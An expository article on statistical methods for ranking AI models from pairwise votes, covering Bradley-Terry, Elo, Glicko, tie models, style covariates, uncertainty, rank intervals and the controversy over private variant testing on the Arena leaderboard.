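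In the example, the first round gives X a strength of 1.4, S 1.3, Y 1.0 and W 0.5. These are the raw win rates doubled, because all opponents still count as equal. Later rounds take account of who the opponents were. Y has overtaken X by the fourth round, and the strengths settle with S and Y each at 4 times W's strength and X at 2.33 times.

Most software reaches the same answer by logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Each comparison becomes a row of data with +1 for one system, −1 for the other and 0 for the rest. The win probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score does not change them, and the evaluator has to choose a reference point. Chiang and colleagues set one model's score to zero. For the same reason, scores from different leaderboards are not comparable.

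Sometimes the data don't determine even the differences between scores. If two groups of systems are never compared with each other, nothing links their scores. If a system has won every comparison, the likelihood keeps rising as its score goes to infinity. In *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil add a penalty for large scores, which keeps the solution finite and unique in such cases.

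How often the evaluator compares each pair affects the best-fitting scores even in the long run, because the statistical model is only approximately right. The scores lean towards the results of the most frequent pairings. Chiang and colleagues therefore weight each vote by one over the probability that the website showed that pair, to estimate the scores that would result if all pairs were equally common. Arena-Rank, the open-source package that LMArena (now Arena) published for computing its leaderboards, also reweights the data so that it treats models with few battles fairly.

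### Rating points

Leaderboards usually present scores on a scale borrowed from chess, where a lead in points is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the odds of winning. In the running example, assistant A won 54% of its comparisons with B. Its odds of winning are 0.54/0.46, or 1.174, and its lead is 400 × log<sub>10</sub>(1.174), or about 28 points. A lead of 100 points corresponds to a win rate of 64%, and a lead of 400 points to a win rate of 91%, or odds of ten to one.

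With W placed at 1,000 points, the four invented systems look like this:

| System | Results | Raw win rate | Bradley-Terry points |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 80–20 against W, 50–50 against Y | 65% | 1,241 |
| Y | 50–50 against S | 50% | 1,241 |
| X | 70–30 against W | 70% | 1,147 |
| W | 30–70 against X, 20–80 against S | 25% | 1,000 |

The factor of 400 is correct only for base-10 logarithms. The Bradley-Terry formula above uses natural logarithms, so its factor is 400/ln 10, or about 173.7. Using 400 with natural logarithms inflates every gap by a factor of 2.3, so a 54% win rate becomes a gap of 64 points instead of 28. Angelopoulos and colleagues write their model with natural logarithms but describe Arena's scores as the coefficients times 400, plus 1,000. If the scale were built that way, a 28-point lead would mean a win rate of only 51.7%. Readers can check a leaderboard's scale by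 comparing the gap between two systems with their head-to-head win rate, if the site publishes it.

### Elo and the order of matches

The chess scale comes from Arpad Elo, whose rating system the United States Chess Federation adopted in 1960. Elo uses the same formula for win probabilities as Bradley-Terry, but updates the ratings after each match instead of fitting all the results at once. If a system with rating *R* had an expected score of *E*, its new rating is

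*R* + *K*(*S* − *E*),

where *S* is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a draw. The constant *K* sets how far one result can move a rating.

Suppose that A and B both start at 1,000 and *K* is 32. If A wins the first match, the ratings become 1,016 and 984. A now has an expected score of 0.546, so if B wins the second match, A loses 17.5 points and B leads by 1,001.5 to 998.5. If the same two results had come in the opposite order, A would be ahead.

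A difference of three points hardly matters, but the order of the votes can have a much larger effect. In the running example, A has 216 wins and B has 184. With *K* set to 4, which is low, A finishes about 275 points behind if all its wins come first and about 320 points ahead if they all come last. Bradley-Terry gives A a lead of 28 points in either case. Real votes arrive in a more mixed order, but the most recent ones still count for more in Elo.

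Giving recent results more weight makes sense in chess because players improve and decline. A fixed version of an AI model doesn't change, so the extra weight on recent votes mostly adds noise. An online score of this kind never converges, which Angelopoulos and colleagues describe as both its benefit and its drawback, since it can follow a changing population of users or prompts. Chiang and colleagues moved Arena from Elo to Bradley-Terry because Bradley-Terry is better for statistical estimation. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) dates the change to December 2023, and Arena's *FAQ* shows that the site still uses Bradley-Terry.

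### Glicko and Markov chains

Glicko, which the statistician Mark Glickman introduced in the 1990s, adds a rating deviation to each Elo rating to measure how uncertain the rating is. The deviation starts high and falls as results accumulate. A newcomer's rating therefore moves quickly, and a result against an opponent with an uncertain rating counts for less. Glicko multiplies the difference between the actual and expected score (*S* − *E*) by 0.67 when the opponent's deviation is 350 points, the usual starting value, and by 0.99 when it is 50 points.

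Markov-chain ranking orders systems by the share of time a random walker spends on each over many steps, without using ratings. At each step, the walker picks one of the current system's past matches at random, then goes to the winner with probability *p* (0.8 is a common choice) or to the loser otherwise. If the chosen destination is the current system, the walker stays there.

This method can badly misrank systems when some have played more matches than others. On the four invented systems, the walker spends 42% of its time on S, 21% on Y, 20% on W and 16% on X. W finishes above X, despite losing to it 70 to 30, because W played twice as many matches and the walker can reach it from two neighbours. Rank Centrality, a related method, removes this distortion by using the win rate in each pairing and the same divisor for every system. In this example, it gives exactly the Bradley-Terry strengths.

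### How much the choice of method matters

In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025) compared Elo, Bradley-Terry, Glicko and a Markov chain on two sets of human votes. The Arena set had 244,978 comparisons of 57 models, spread very unevenly, with 954 to 30,416 per model. The SLAM set had 2,858 comparisons of 11 models, with 501 to 529 per model.

In one test, the team took triples of models in which the votes favoured the first over the second and the second over the third, and counted how often the final ranking kept that order. In another, they fitted each method to three quarters of the votes and predicted how many of the remaining comparisons each model would win. The F1 score measures the overlap between predicted and actual wins, and a score of 1 is a perfect match.

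| Method | Triples kept, Arena | Triples kept, SLAM | F1, Arena | F1, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 77.3% | 56.7% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Elo | 68.2% | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 53.3% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51.4% | 51.7% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

On the balanced SLAM data, the four methods predicted almost equally well, and their rankings correlated with raw win rate at 0.91 or higher. On the uneven Arena data, the Markov chain's correlation with raw win rate fell from 0.98 to 0.78. Daynauth and colleagues recommend Glicko for large, uneven datasets and Bradley-Terry for small or evenly distributed ones. They advise against Elo despite its high F1 score on Arena, because its results varied greatly with *K* and the order of the matches.

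The case against Bradley-Terry on uneven data is weaker than it appears from the table. Daynauth and colleagues think its F1 score was low because lopsided records, such as GPT-4 Turbo's 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses, led it to overestimate strong systems. But an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit reproduces each system's total wins exactly. Elo uses the same probability formula, so it should not do much better than maximum-likelihood scores on held-out votes of the same kind. Implementation details may explain the gap.

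A second study found the opposite order. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) went through three sets of Arena votes in the order users cast them and predicted each outcome from the ratings at that moment. Glicko-2 (a later version of Glicko), TrueSkill (a Bayesian system from video games) and an online form of Bradley-Terry were about equally accurate. Elo was less accurate by a median of 3.6 percentage points.

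Bradley-Terry is the best default for a fixed collection of judgements about systems that don't change. It needs no tuning, and the order of the judgements doesn't affect its scores. Glicko's main advantage is that it treats new systems' ratings as more uncertain, but an evaluator can get the same protection by reporting the uncertainty of each Bradley-Terry score.

### Ties

The basic Bradley-Terry model doesn't allow for ties, which Tang and colleagues found make up 30 to 40% of Arena votes. The usual solution is to count a tie as half a win for each side. Arena's early code did this by recording a tie as one win and one loss for each side. This gives a tie twice the weight of a decisive vote, unless decisive votes are also counted twice.

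How ties are counted affects the size of a lead. In the earlier example of 400 judgements, with 172 wins for A, 140 for B and 88 ties, A leads by 28 Elo points if ties count as half-wins. The lead is 36 points if the evaluator leaves ties out, and 23 points if each tie counts as a full win and a full loss while decisive votes count once.

Other models make a tie a separate outcome. In the Rao–Kupper model of 1967, a judge declares a tie when the difference between two answers falls below a threshold. Davidson's model of 1970 gives the three outcomes probabilities in proportion to

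*s*<sub>A</sub> (A wins), *s*<sub>B</sub> (B wins) and ν√(*s*<sub>A</sub>*s*<sub>B</sub>) (tie),

where *s* is again a system's strength and ν sets how common ties are. For the 400 judgements above, the strengths are in the ratio 172 to 140 and ν is 0.57. The lead is 36 points, as it was without the ties, but the model can now also predict how often the two will tie. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) describes a general framework that covers wins and losses, ties, and numerical margins of victory.

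Both tie models use a single tie parameter for all pairs and imply that ties are most common between equally strong systems. Real pairs vary more than these models allow. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli et al., 2024) introduces a model that gives each pair its own tie parameter. Fifty systems form 1,225 pairs, which is too many parameters to estimate separately, so the model builds them from a small number of factors for each system. The model is useful for predicting how often two particular systems will tie.

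A tie may also be poor evidence that two systems are equally good. Tang and colleagues found almost no connection between the gap in two models' ratings and how often they tied. Ties were 37% more likely on prompts that GPT-4.1 rated very easy and 35% more likely on those it rated highly objective. For example, two models that both correctly name the capital of France will tie even if one is much better at other tasks.

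The standard Elo update moves two ratings closer together after a draw. When Tang and colleagues skipped those updates, predictions improved for all four rating systems, with average relative improvements ranging from 0.5% (TrueSkill) to 3.0% (Elo). Skipping the same number of votes at random made no difference, so the gain did not come just from using less data. These results apply to ratings that are updated after each vote, and they don't justify leaving the number of ties out of a report.

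### Style and other covariates

Voters may prefer an answer for its length or layout as well as its content. Because Bradley-Terry is a regression, an evaluator can add such features as extra terms, called covariates:

log-odds that A wins = θ<sub>A</sub> − θ<sub>B</sub> + γ*z*,

where *z* measures the difference in style between the two answers and γ is the estimated effect of that difference. The scores then estimate how the systems would compare if their answers had the same style.

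*Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the research group that started Arena, introduced this method to the leaderboard. It measures style by an answer's length and its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. Before a final normalization, the length term is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (the word pieces that models process) therefore differ by only 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33.

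Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249 compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. In the formula above, a difference of one normalized unit in length would raise the longer answer's win rate from 50% to 56%. With all four controls, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Controlling for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus only to 14th, and controlling for formatting alone moved it to 8th.

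These adjusted scores measure substance only imperfectly. LMSYS points out that the analysis is observational and that length may correlate with quality. A step-by-step explanation of a reasoning problem, for example, is both longer and more useful than a bare answer. Controlling for length then removes some of the credit for real quality. An experiment that randomly varied the length of answers while keeping their content the same would better separate the effect of length from that of quality.

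Covariates can also correct for biases in how a site collects votes. In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of its one-model chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same organization as the model used earlier in the conversation. When Arena started counting these votes in May 2026, it added a covariate for each bias. This correction is less open to doubt than the one for style, because being on the left doesn't make an answer better.

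Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the model to agents made of several parts. The underlying language model, the tools and the software framework each get a score, and the agent's strength is the sum of these scores. Other extensions give more weight to reliable judges.

### Pairwise results or a score for each system

If judges or programs can score every answer separately, an evaluator could rank systems by average score instead of comparing answers in pairs. Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, tested both approaches on three datasets with known answers. Nine models classified comments by toxicity, eight classified film reviews, and six rewrote text to reverse its emotional tone. For the pairwise ranking, they counted the output closer to the correct answer as the winner and combined the results with Bradley-Terry.

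On the toxic comments, the pairwise (Bradley-Terry) ranking put XGBoost first, although it had the lowest accuracy of the nine models (75.4%). Most of the models gave a probability that a comment was toxic, but XGBoost gave only 0 or 1. When it was right, its answer was closer to the truth than a probability such as 0.9, so it won a large share of its comparisons. After Levtsov and Ustalov rounded all the outputs to 0 or 1, the correlation between the pairwise ranking and accuracy rose from −0.23 to 0.93. The accuracy figures are approximate because they used the majority vote of the nine models in place of the dataset's true labels, which were unavailable.

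In the rewriting task, rare, severe errors affected the ranking by average score more than the pairwise ranking. Levtsov and Ustalov added long random strings to 5% of each model's outputs. This raised the best model's average edit distance (the number of character changes needed to match the reference text) from 162 to 273, which was worse than the 230 of the runner-up's undamaged outputs. In the pairwise ranking, the best model's damaged version still came well ahead of the undamaged runner-up.

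A pairwise result shows which answer was better but not by how much, so a disastrous answer counts against a system no more than one slightly worse than its rival's. Levtsov and Ustalov consider this an advantage, because pairwise comparison can identify promising models that global scores underrate. It would be a serious defect when evaluating an agent that occasionally deletes a user's files. Where rare failures matter, an evaluator should count them separately, whatever the ranking method.

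They recommend global scores when quality is easy to define and pairwise comparisons when it is hard, as with most generated text. Pairwise rankings needed more data when ties were common, but in a simulation on the rewriting data, the ranking still had a correlation of 0.8 with the one based on average scores when half the comparisons were ties. The two classification datasets predate the widespread use of chatbots. A formula picked the winners in all three datasets, so the study doesn't show how human judges would have compared the same outputs.

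### One ranking for users who disagree

Giving each system a single score means treating disagreement between judges as noise around a shared preference. If groups of users want different things, the ranking depends on how the method combines their preferences.

Suppose that 60% of users prefer A to B and B to C, while the other 40% prefer B to C and C to A. Judges drawn at random from these users compare each pair equally often. A beats B 60% of the time and C 60% of the time, and B always beats C. The average win rates are 70% for B, 60% for A and 20% for C. Bradley-Terry therefore ranks B first and predicts that B will beat A 58% of the time, even though B loses to A 60% of the time.

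Voting theorists have argued about such cases since the eighteenth century. Ranking by average win rate is equivalent to the Borda count, in which each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. Condorcet held that an option that beats every other by a majority should win, and here that is A. Copeland's rule extends this idea to a full ranking by counting how many opponents each option beats by a majority. A beats two, B beats one and C beats none, so the ranking is A, B, C.

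There are good arguments for either winner. Every user ranks B first or second, whereas 40% rank A last, so B may be the better choice for a company that has to give everyone the same assistant. But without C, A beats B by 60 to 40 and wins under both rules, so B's lead depends on including a system that nobody ranks first. On a public leaderboard, the company behind B could exploit this by entering variants of its own model that B reliably beats.

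Majority rules treat a 51% win like a 99% win, so a few noisy judgements can reverse a close result. They also need enough direct comparisons of every pair, while Bradley-Terry can connect systems that were never compared directly. If preferences run in a cycle, there may be no majority winner. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable conditions, including that the order of two options should not depend on a third.

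Separate rankings for different groups avoid the compromise when users can choose for themselves. In the example, 60% of users would pick A and the rest would pick B, so everyone would get their first choice. But each ranking would be less precise because it would use fewer votes. Dividing the votes equally among ten groups makes the standard error within each group about 3.2 times as large. Rankings for individuals are even harder to estimate from votes alone, because the first 240,000 Arena votes came from about 90,000 people, an average of fewer than three each.

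A pooled ranking makes sense for choosing one default system for a known population, as long as the voters resemble that population. Its publisher should also give the win rate for each pair, so that readers can see where the observed results differ from the model's predictions, as they do for A and B here. Groups that are large enough can have their own rankings.

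## How certain a place in the ranking is

In the invented ranking of W, X, S and Y, Y leads X by 94 points, although no judge compared the two. An evaluator needs the standard error of that lead to tell whether it could be due to chance. An interval around each score is not enough, because a system's place in the ranking depends on the differences between scores.

### Three kinds of standard error

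The Bradley-Terry scores are the values that make the observed results most probable. If a small change in a score would make the results much less probable, the data determine that score precisely. The curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak measures this. Each comparison adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the curvature, where *p* is the predicted probability that the first system wins. An even match adds 0.25, while a match that one side wins 90% of the time adds only 0.09. For two systems compared *n* times, the variance of the difference between their scores is

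1 / [*n* *p*(1 − *p*)].

In the running example, the curvature is 400 × 0.54 × 0.46 = 99.4, so the standard error of assistant A's lead is √(1/99.4) = 0.100 in natural-log units, or 17.4 rating points. The lead is 28 points, with a 95% interval from −6 to 62. With more than two systems, the curvature is a matrix, and inverting it gives a variance for each score and a covariance for each pair of scores.

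This method assumes that the judgements are independent and that the Bradley-Terry model predicts the win probabilities correctly. The robust or "sandwich" formula drops the second assumption by measuring the noise in the data instead of deriving it from the model. For two systems, the variance becomes

Σ(*y* − *p*)² / [*n* *p*(1 − *p*)]²,

where *y* is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a tie. In matrix form, the measured noise sits between two copies of the inverted curvature, hence the name. With 172 wins for A, 140 for B and 88 ties, the sum is 77.4 instead of 99.4, because a tie is never far from the predicted 0.54. The standard error falls from 17.4 points to 15.4.

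The evaluator can allow for clusters by adding up the gaps *y* − *p* within each cluster before squaring, as with the clustered standard error for a win rate. The formula is accurate only when there are many independent judgements or clusters. If the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, the formula still correctly describes the uncertainty of the best-fitting scores, but those scores may predict some pairings badly.

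The bootstrap refits the scores to perhaps a thousand resamples of the judgements, and the spread of each score or difference across the resamples estimates its standard error. Like the sandwich formula, it doesn't require the model to be right, but the evaluator must again keep clusters together. It is slow, and with few judgements there may be some resamples in which a system wins every comparison and so gets an infinite score.

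The three methods usually give similar results in large, unclustered samples. LMArena replaced the bootstrap with a direct formula in its Arena-Rank package. Together with other changes, this made the calculation more than 30 times faster.

### Uncertainty along a chain

The judges compared X and Y only through W and S. Y's lead over X is therefore Y's lead over S, plus S's lead over W, minus X's lead over W. The errors in these three results are independent, so their variances add.

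| Lead | Result | Log-odds | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| S over W | 80–20 | 1.386 | 0.0625 |
| Y over S | 50–50 | 0 | 0.0400 |
| X over W | 70–30 | 0.847 | 0.0476 |
| **Y over X** | never compared | **0.539** | **0.1501** |

The standard error is √0.1501 = 0.387, and the 95% interval for the log-odds runs from −0.22 to 1.30. The predicted win probability of 63% therefore has an interval from 45% to 79%, even though it is based on 300 comparisons. About 29 direct comparisons of X and Y would have given the same precision. With 300 direct comparisons and the same win rate, the interval would have run from 58% to 68%.

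The same data show why it's risky to judge the difference between two systems from the standard errors of their individual scores. With W fixed at 1,000 points, the standard error is 43 points for S's score, 56 for Y's and zero for W's. Fixing S instead would make S's error zero, but the standard error of the difference between S and Y is 35 points whichever system is fixed. Treating the two published errors as independent would give √(43² + 56²) = 71 points, about twice the correct figure, because both scores include the error in S's comparison with W, which cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

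### Overlapping intervals do not prove a tie

Suppose two systems have independent scores of 1450 and 1435, each with a 95% interval of plus or minus 10 points. The intervals run from 1440 to 1460 and from 1425 to 1445, so they overlap, but the difference between the scores is significant at the 5% level.

The margin of error for the difference is less than 20 points, the sum of the two scores' margins, because the scores are unlikely to be far off in opposite directions at once. When errors are independent, the squares of their margins add, so the margin for the difference is √(10² + 10²) = 14.1 points. The difference is 15 ± 14.1 points, an interval from 0.9 to 29.1, with a p-value of 0.04.

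When two scores are independent and have equally wide intervals, their difference is significant if it exceeds 1.41 times the margin of error of either score. The intervals stop overlapping only when the difference exceeds twice the margin of error. An evaluator who waits until the intervals no longer overlap is in effect using a significance threshold of about 0.006 instead of 0.05. When two scores share errors, as S's and Y's do, an even smaller difference can be significant.

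### Arena's rank spread

Arena turns the intervals around its scores into a range of possible places for each model, which it calls the rank spread. According to LMArena, a model's best rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose upper limits are above its lower limit. Here is how the rule works for five invented systems, of which N is new and has few judgements:

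| System | Score | 95% interval | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1480 | 1472–1488 | 1 |
| Q | 1450 | 1440–1460 | 2–4 |
| R | 1435 | 1425–1445 | 2–4 |
| N | 1430 | 1395–1465 | 2–5 |
| T | 1410 | 1400–1420 | 4–5 |

R could rank as high as second, because only P's interval starts above 1445. It could rank as low as fourth, because three other systems (P, Q and N) have upper limits above 1425.

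Arena used to show only the best of these ranks. N's interval is so wide that, under this "optimistic" method, N would have tied for second place with Q and R, even though its score is 20 points below Q's. LMArena changed the method because it favoured models with uncertain scores, especially new ones. The leaderboard now sorts models by score, with no ties, and shows the best and worst ranks with equal emphasis.

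The spread for R is wider than a direct test would make it. R and Q have the scores from the previous example, so Q is significantly better and R should be third at best. LMArena's announcement also calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, which can be wrong even when their score intervals don't overlap. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) lists the spreads of 45 models in a set of about 140,000 Arena votes. Claude Opus 4 could be anywhere from 19th to 24th, and a reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4 from 24th to 31st, yet Opus's score interval is entirely above Sonnet's. Both could be 24th only because a third model, Grok 3 Mini High, has a wide interval and could be above Opus or below Sonnet.

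In other cases the spread may be too narrow. Each interval has a 95% chance of containing its model's score, but with 45 independent intervals, the chance that all of them do is only 10%. The rule therefore doesn't establish how likely a model's true rank is to be inside its spread.

The spread also does not include bias or changes in what the site measures. When Arena began counting votes from its one-model chats in May 2026, the extra votes narrowed the intervals but also shifted the mix of prompts towards longer and harder ones, with more coding. After such a change, the narrower interval is partly for a different win rate from the one the site was estimating before.

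### Correcting for many comparisons

Forty-five systems form 990 pairs. If all the systems were equally good and an evaluator tested every pair at the 5% level, about 50 pairs would appear to differ. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests.

Holm's procedure gives the same protection and finds more real differences. It sorts the *K* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/*K*, the next with 0.05/(*K* − 1), and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold, and only the earlier ones count as significant. The chance of at least one false positive, called the familywise error rate, is at most 5%, however the tests are correlated.

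To see why, suppose that *K*₀ of the tested pairs are equal. Before its first false rejection, the procedure can have rejected at most the *K* − *K*₀ other hypotheses, so its threshold at that point is at most 0.05/*K*₀. The probability that any of the *K*₀ equal pairs has a p-value that low is at most *K*₀ × 0.05/*K*₀, or 5%.

A false-discovery correction instead limits the expected share of mistakes among the differences declared significant. The usual method, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, compares the *k*-th smallest p-value with 0.05*k*/*K*. It finds the largest p-value at or below its threshold and accepts that one and all smaller ones. With five invented p-values, the thresholds are:

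| p-value | Holm | False discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.012 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.021 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Holm's procedure stops at 0.021 and accepts two differences, while the false-discovery method accepts four. The false-discovery method's guarantee holds for tests that are independent or have some kinds of positive correlation, but comparisons that share a system don't always meet this condition. A stricter version divides the thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*K* so that the guarantee holds under any correlation, and it would accept only one difference here.

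A false-discovery correction suits a team that screens fifty variants and retests the promising ones. Holm's procedure is better for published claims about particular systems. It's also the right kind of correction for ranks, because one false difference is enough to put a rank interval in the wrong place.

### Rank intervals with a guarantee

The standard way to build a rank interval for a system is to find which other systems are significantly better or worse than it, after correcting for the number of comparisons. The system's best possible rank is one plus the number of significantly better systems, and its worst is the total number of systems minus the number of significantly worse ones. If every declared difference is real, the interval contains the true rank.

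Al Mohamad, Goeman and van Zwet (2017) applied this idea to 64 Dutch hospitals in *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions*. They describe their method as the first to give valid simultaneous intervals for ranks, meaning that there is a 95% probability that all the intervals are correct. It uses Tukey's test, which widens the interval for each difference between hospitals so that all the intervals hold together.

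The rule behind Arena's spread is slightly stricter than Tukey's test for a handful of systems and too lenient for a long leaderboard, if all the ranges are meant to be right at once. Suppose again that scores are independent and each has a margin of 10 points. Arena's rule requires a gap of 20 points, at which score intervals stop overlapping. Tukey's test requires a gap of 19.7 points among five systems and about 28 among 45.

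Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2024), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighbourhoods and Academic Achievement*, developed intervals that need weaker assumptions and can account for correlated scores. They distinguish between an interval for the rank of one chosen item, intervals for the whole ranking, and a set of all the items that could be among the best. A worked example in the 2020 version ranks five areas of the United States by how far children from poor families rise in the income distribution. Trenton ranks third, but its interval runs from second to fourth, and four of the five areas could be among the top two.

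Mogstad and colleagues found that the international ranking of school systems held up well, as did the ranking of the 50 most populous US areas, but the ranking of all US areas was much less informative. They also re-examined the data behind an experiment in Seattle that had helped poor families move to neighbourhoods ranked in the top third of the county for upward mobility. Those neighbourhoods were not statistically better than the rest, so the differences in ranking that guided the moves may have been noise.

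Bootstrapping the ranks themselves, by refitting the ranking to many resamples of the data and recording each system's range of places, is unreliable when systems are nearly equal. If ten systems are equally good, one will come last by luck, and the resamples will keep it near the bottom because they start from the same lucky and unlucky scores. In simulations by Neuhof and Benjamini, bootstrap intervals with a nominal coverage of at least 90% contained the true ranks only 66% of the time when there were ties, compared with 98% for their own method.

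That method runs Holm's procedure twice for each model, once to find better models and once to find worse ones, each at the 2.5% level. On the 45 Arena models, it gave the same range as Arena's spread for 23, a wider one for 21 and a narrower one for Magistral Medium. Magistral Medium's score interval overlaps with that of Mistral Small 3.1, so under Arena's rule it could be 43rd. But the 19.6-point gap between them is significant even after Holm's correction, so the Holm range includes only 44th and 45th.

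These intervals hold with 95% probability for each model separately, not for all 45 at once. They also don't apply to a model picked because it came first. To identify the best model, the evaluator needs a set of possible winners, like the one provided by *The Leaderboard Lottery*, a study of benchmark rankings. On data modelled on the Open LLM Leaderboard, the study found that the top-ranked model was truly the best only 0 to 58% of the time. Sets built to include the true winner with 95% probability contained between 8 and 35 models. A buyer could reasonably choose from such a set by price or speed.

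*csranks* (2024) describes an R package for computing rank intervals, although Neuhof and Benjamini warn that the package relies on a normal approximation and doesn't suit small samples. *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues, 2024) proposes also using verdicts from AI judges to construct rank sets.

### Places that depend on the prompt

A model's rank can change with the type of prompt, so Avelar Menendez and colleagues give each model a baseline score plus an adjustment for each feature of the prompt, such as its length or whether it involves code. They then calculate intervals for the differences between models at a chosen combination of features and count the significant differences, as before.

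They applied this to ten models and ten categories of Arena prompts. Grok-4 ranked first for creative prompts and last for complex coding prompts, and in both cases the interval included no other place. Qwen-Max ranked second for complex coding prompts, with an interval from 1 to 3, and ninth for creative prompts, with an interval from 4 to 10.

Most of the results were less clear. For prompts tagged only as problem solving, eight of the ten models could have been first. In the analysis of prompt length, GPT-4-1106 was clearly first among the five older models and Vicuna-7B clearly last on prompts shorter than 14 tokens. On prompts longer than about 1,127 tokens, every model could have had any rank.

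The clearest results also depend on strong assumptions. The score for a complex coding prompt is the sum of six category adjustments, so the model leaves out any additional effect of combining those categories. The analysis splits long conversations into separate comparisons and treats them as independent, which may make the intervals too narrow. A direct comparison of Grok-4 and Qwen-Max on a few hundred coding prompts would be stronger evidence.

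Neuhof and Benjamini estimate where a model is likely to rank on a new task. They calculate a rank interval for the model on each existing task, then form a range from a lower quantile of the lower limits to an upper quantile of the upper limits. If the new task resembles the old ones, this range has a known minimum chance of containing the model's rank. In their main examples that minimum is only 45%, because they chose narrow ranges that describe typical tasks.

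In the MMLU data, none of the 15 models could be told apart in abstract algebra, but they fell into distinct groups in high-school macroeconomics. More questions per subject would make the ranks in each subject more precise, but would not necessarily narrow the range of ranks to expect in a new subject, because models' true ranks differ between subjects.

### The best of many variants

Selection can bias a score even when every judgement is sound. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good variants of a model, each scored with a standard error of 5 points, and publishes the one with the highest score. If the errors are independent and normal, the published score will be about 2 standard errors, or 10 points, too high on average.

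| Equal variants tested | Expected overestimate of the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 2.8 points |
| 10 | 7.7 points |
| 27 | 10 points |
| 50 | 11.2 points |

The usual 95% confidence interval around the winner's score has only about a 50% chance of containing the winner's true score. It misses whenever the highest of the 27 errors exceeds 1.96 standard errors, and the chance that none of them does is 0.975²⁷.

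If the variants differ in quality, choosing the one with the highest score also brings a real gain. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the measurement error is still 5. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(10² + 5²) = 11.2, and the best of 27 will score about 22 points above the average. Measurement error accounts for 25/125, or a fifth, of the variance, so about 18 of those points reflect better quality and about 4.5 are luck that inflates the chosen model's score.

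### The dispute over private testing

Companies could test variants in this way on Arena without publishing the results. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million Arena comparisons of 243 models and found 27 private variants from Meta in the period before the release of Llama 4. They also found 10 from Google in the first three months of 2025 and none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard.

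The estimates of the benefit from testing several variants are inconsistent. The gain from testing 10 variants is about 100 points in the summary of one simulation, while the gain from testing 20 is about 50 in the main text. Both figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ, so they can't show how much any real company gained.

The team also submitted real models. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. A gap of 17 points is unsurprising when each score has an interval of roughly ±20, but a company that could choose which score to publish could still have gained four places by picking the higher one. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Their intervals overlap slightly, but the gap is significant at the 5% level if the scores are independent, so part of it probably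 reflects a real difference in quality.

Arena replied that any provider could test several variants and that it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024. It estimated the selection effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, which matches the table above for a standard error of 5. It also argued that the bias disappears as new users vote on the released model.

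Arena is right that new votes reduce the bias, but how quickly they do so depends on how the old votes are used. If the chosen variant has 3,000 votes from testing and a 10-point bias, 2,000 equally weighted new votes would reduce the bias to 6 points, and 27,000 would reduce it to 1 point. Calculating the score from the new votes alone would remove the bias immediately, but the interval would be wider at first.

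Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, which companies can use for training. When they trained a model on data that was 70% from Arena, its win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark of similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that human voters would prefer the model by the same margin. Singh and colleagues also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 models, although it listed only 47 as retired. This can make old scores unreliable, because retired models never face newer opponents and prompts.

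The case of Llama 4 suggests that selection noise was not the largest problem. Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its listed model had been customized for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). In the votes that Neuhof and Benjamini analysed, that experimental version ranked 7th with 1,070 points, while the openly released Llama 4 Maverick ranked 38th with 939. A gap of about 130 points corresponds to a win rate of 68%, far more than luck among 27 equal variants could produce.

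Arena has since changed its rules. Under its May 2025 policy (LMArena, 2025), a score was provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes after its release, but only if the company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. The version dated 30 April 2026 (Arena, 2026) marks the score of any model with pre-release votes as preliminary until the model has "enough" new ones, and no longer specifies a number. A provider that wants an early listing must also confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release.

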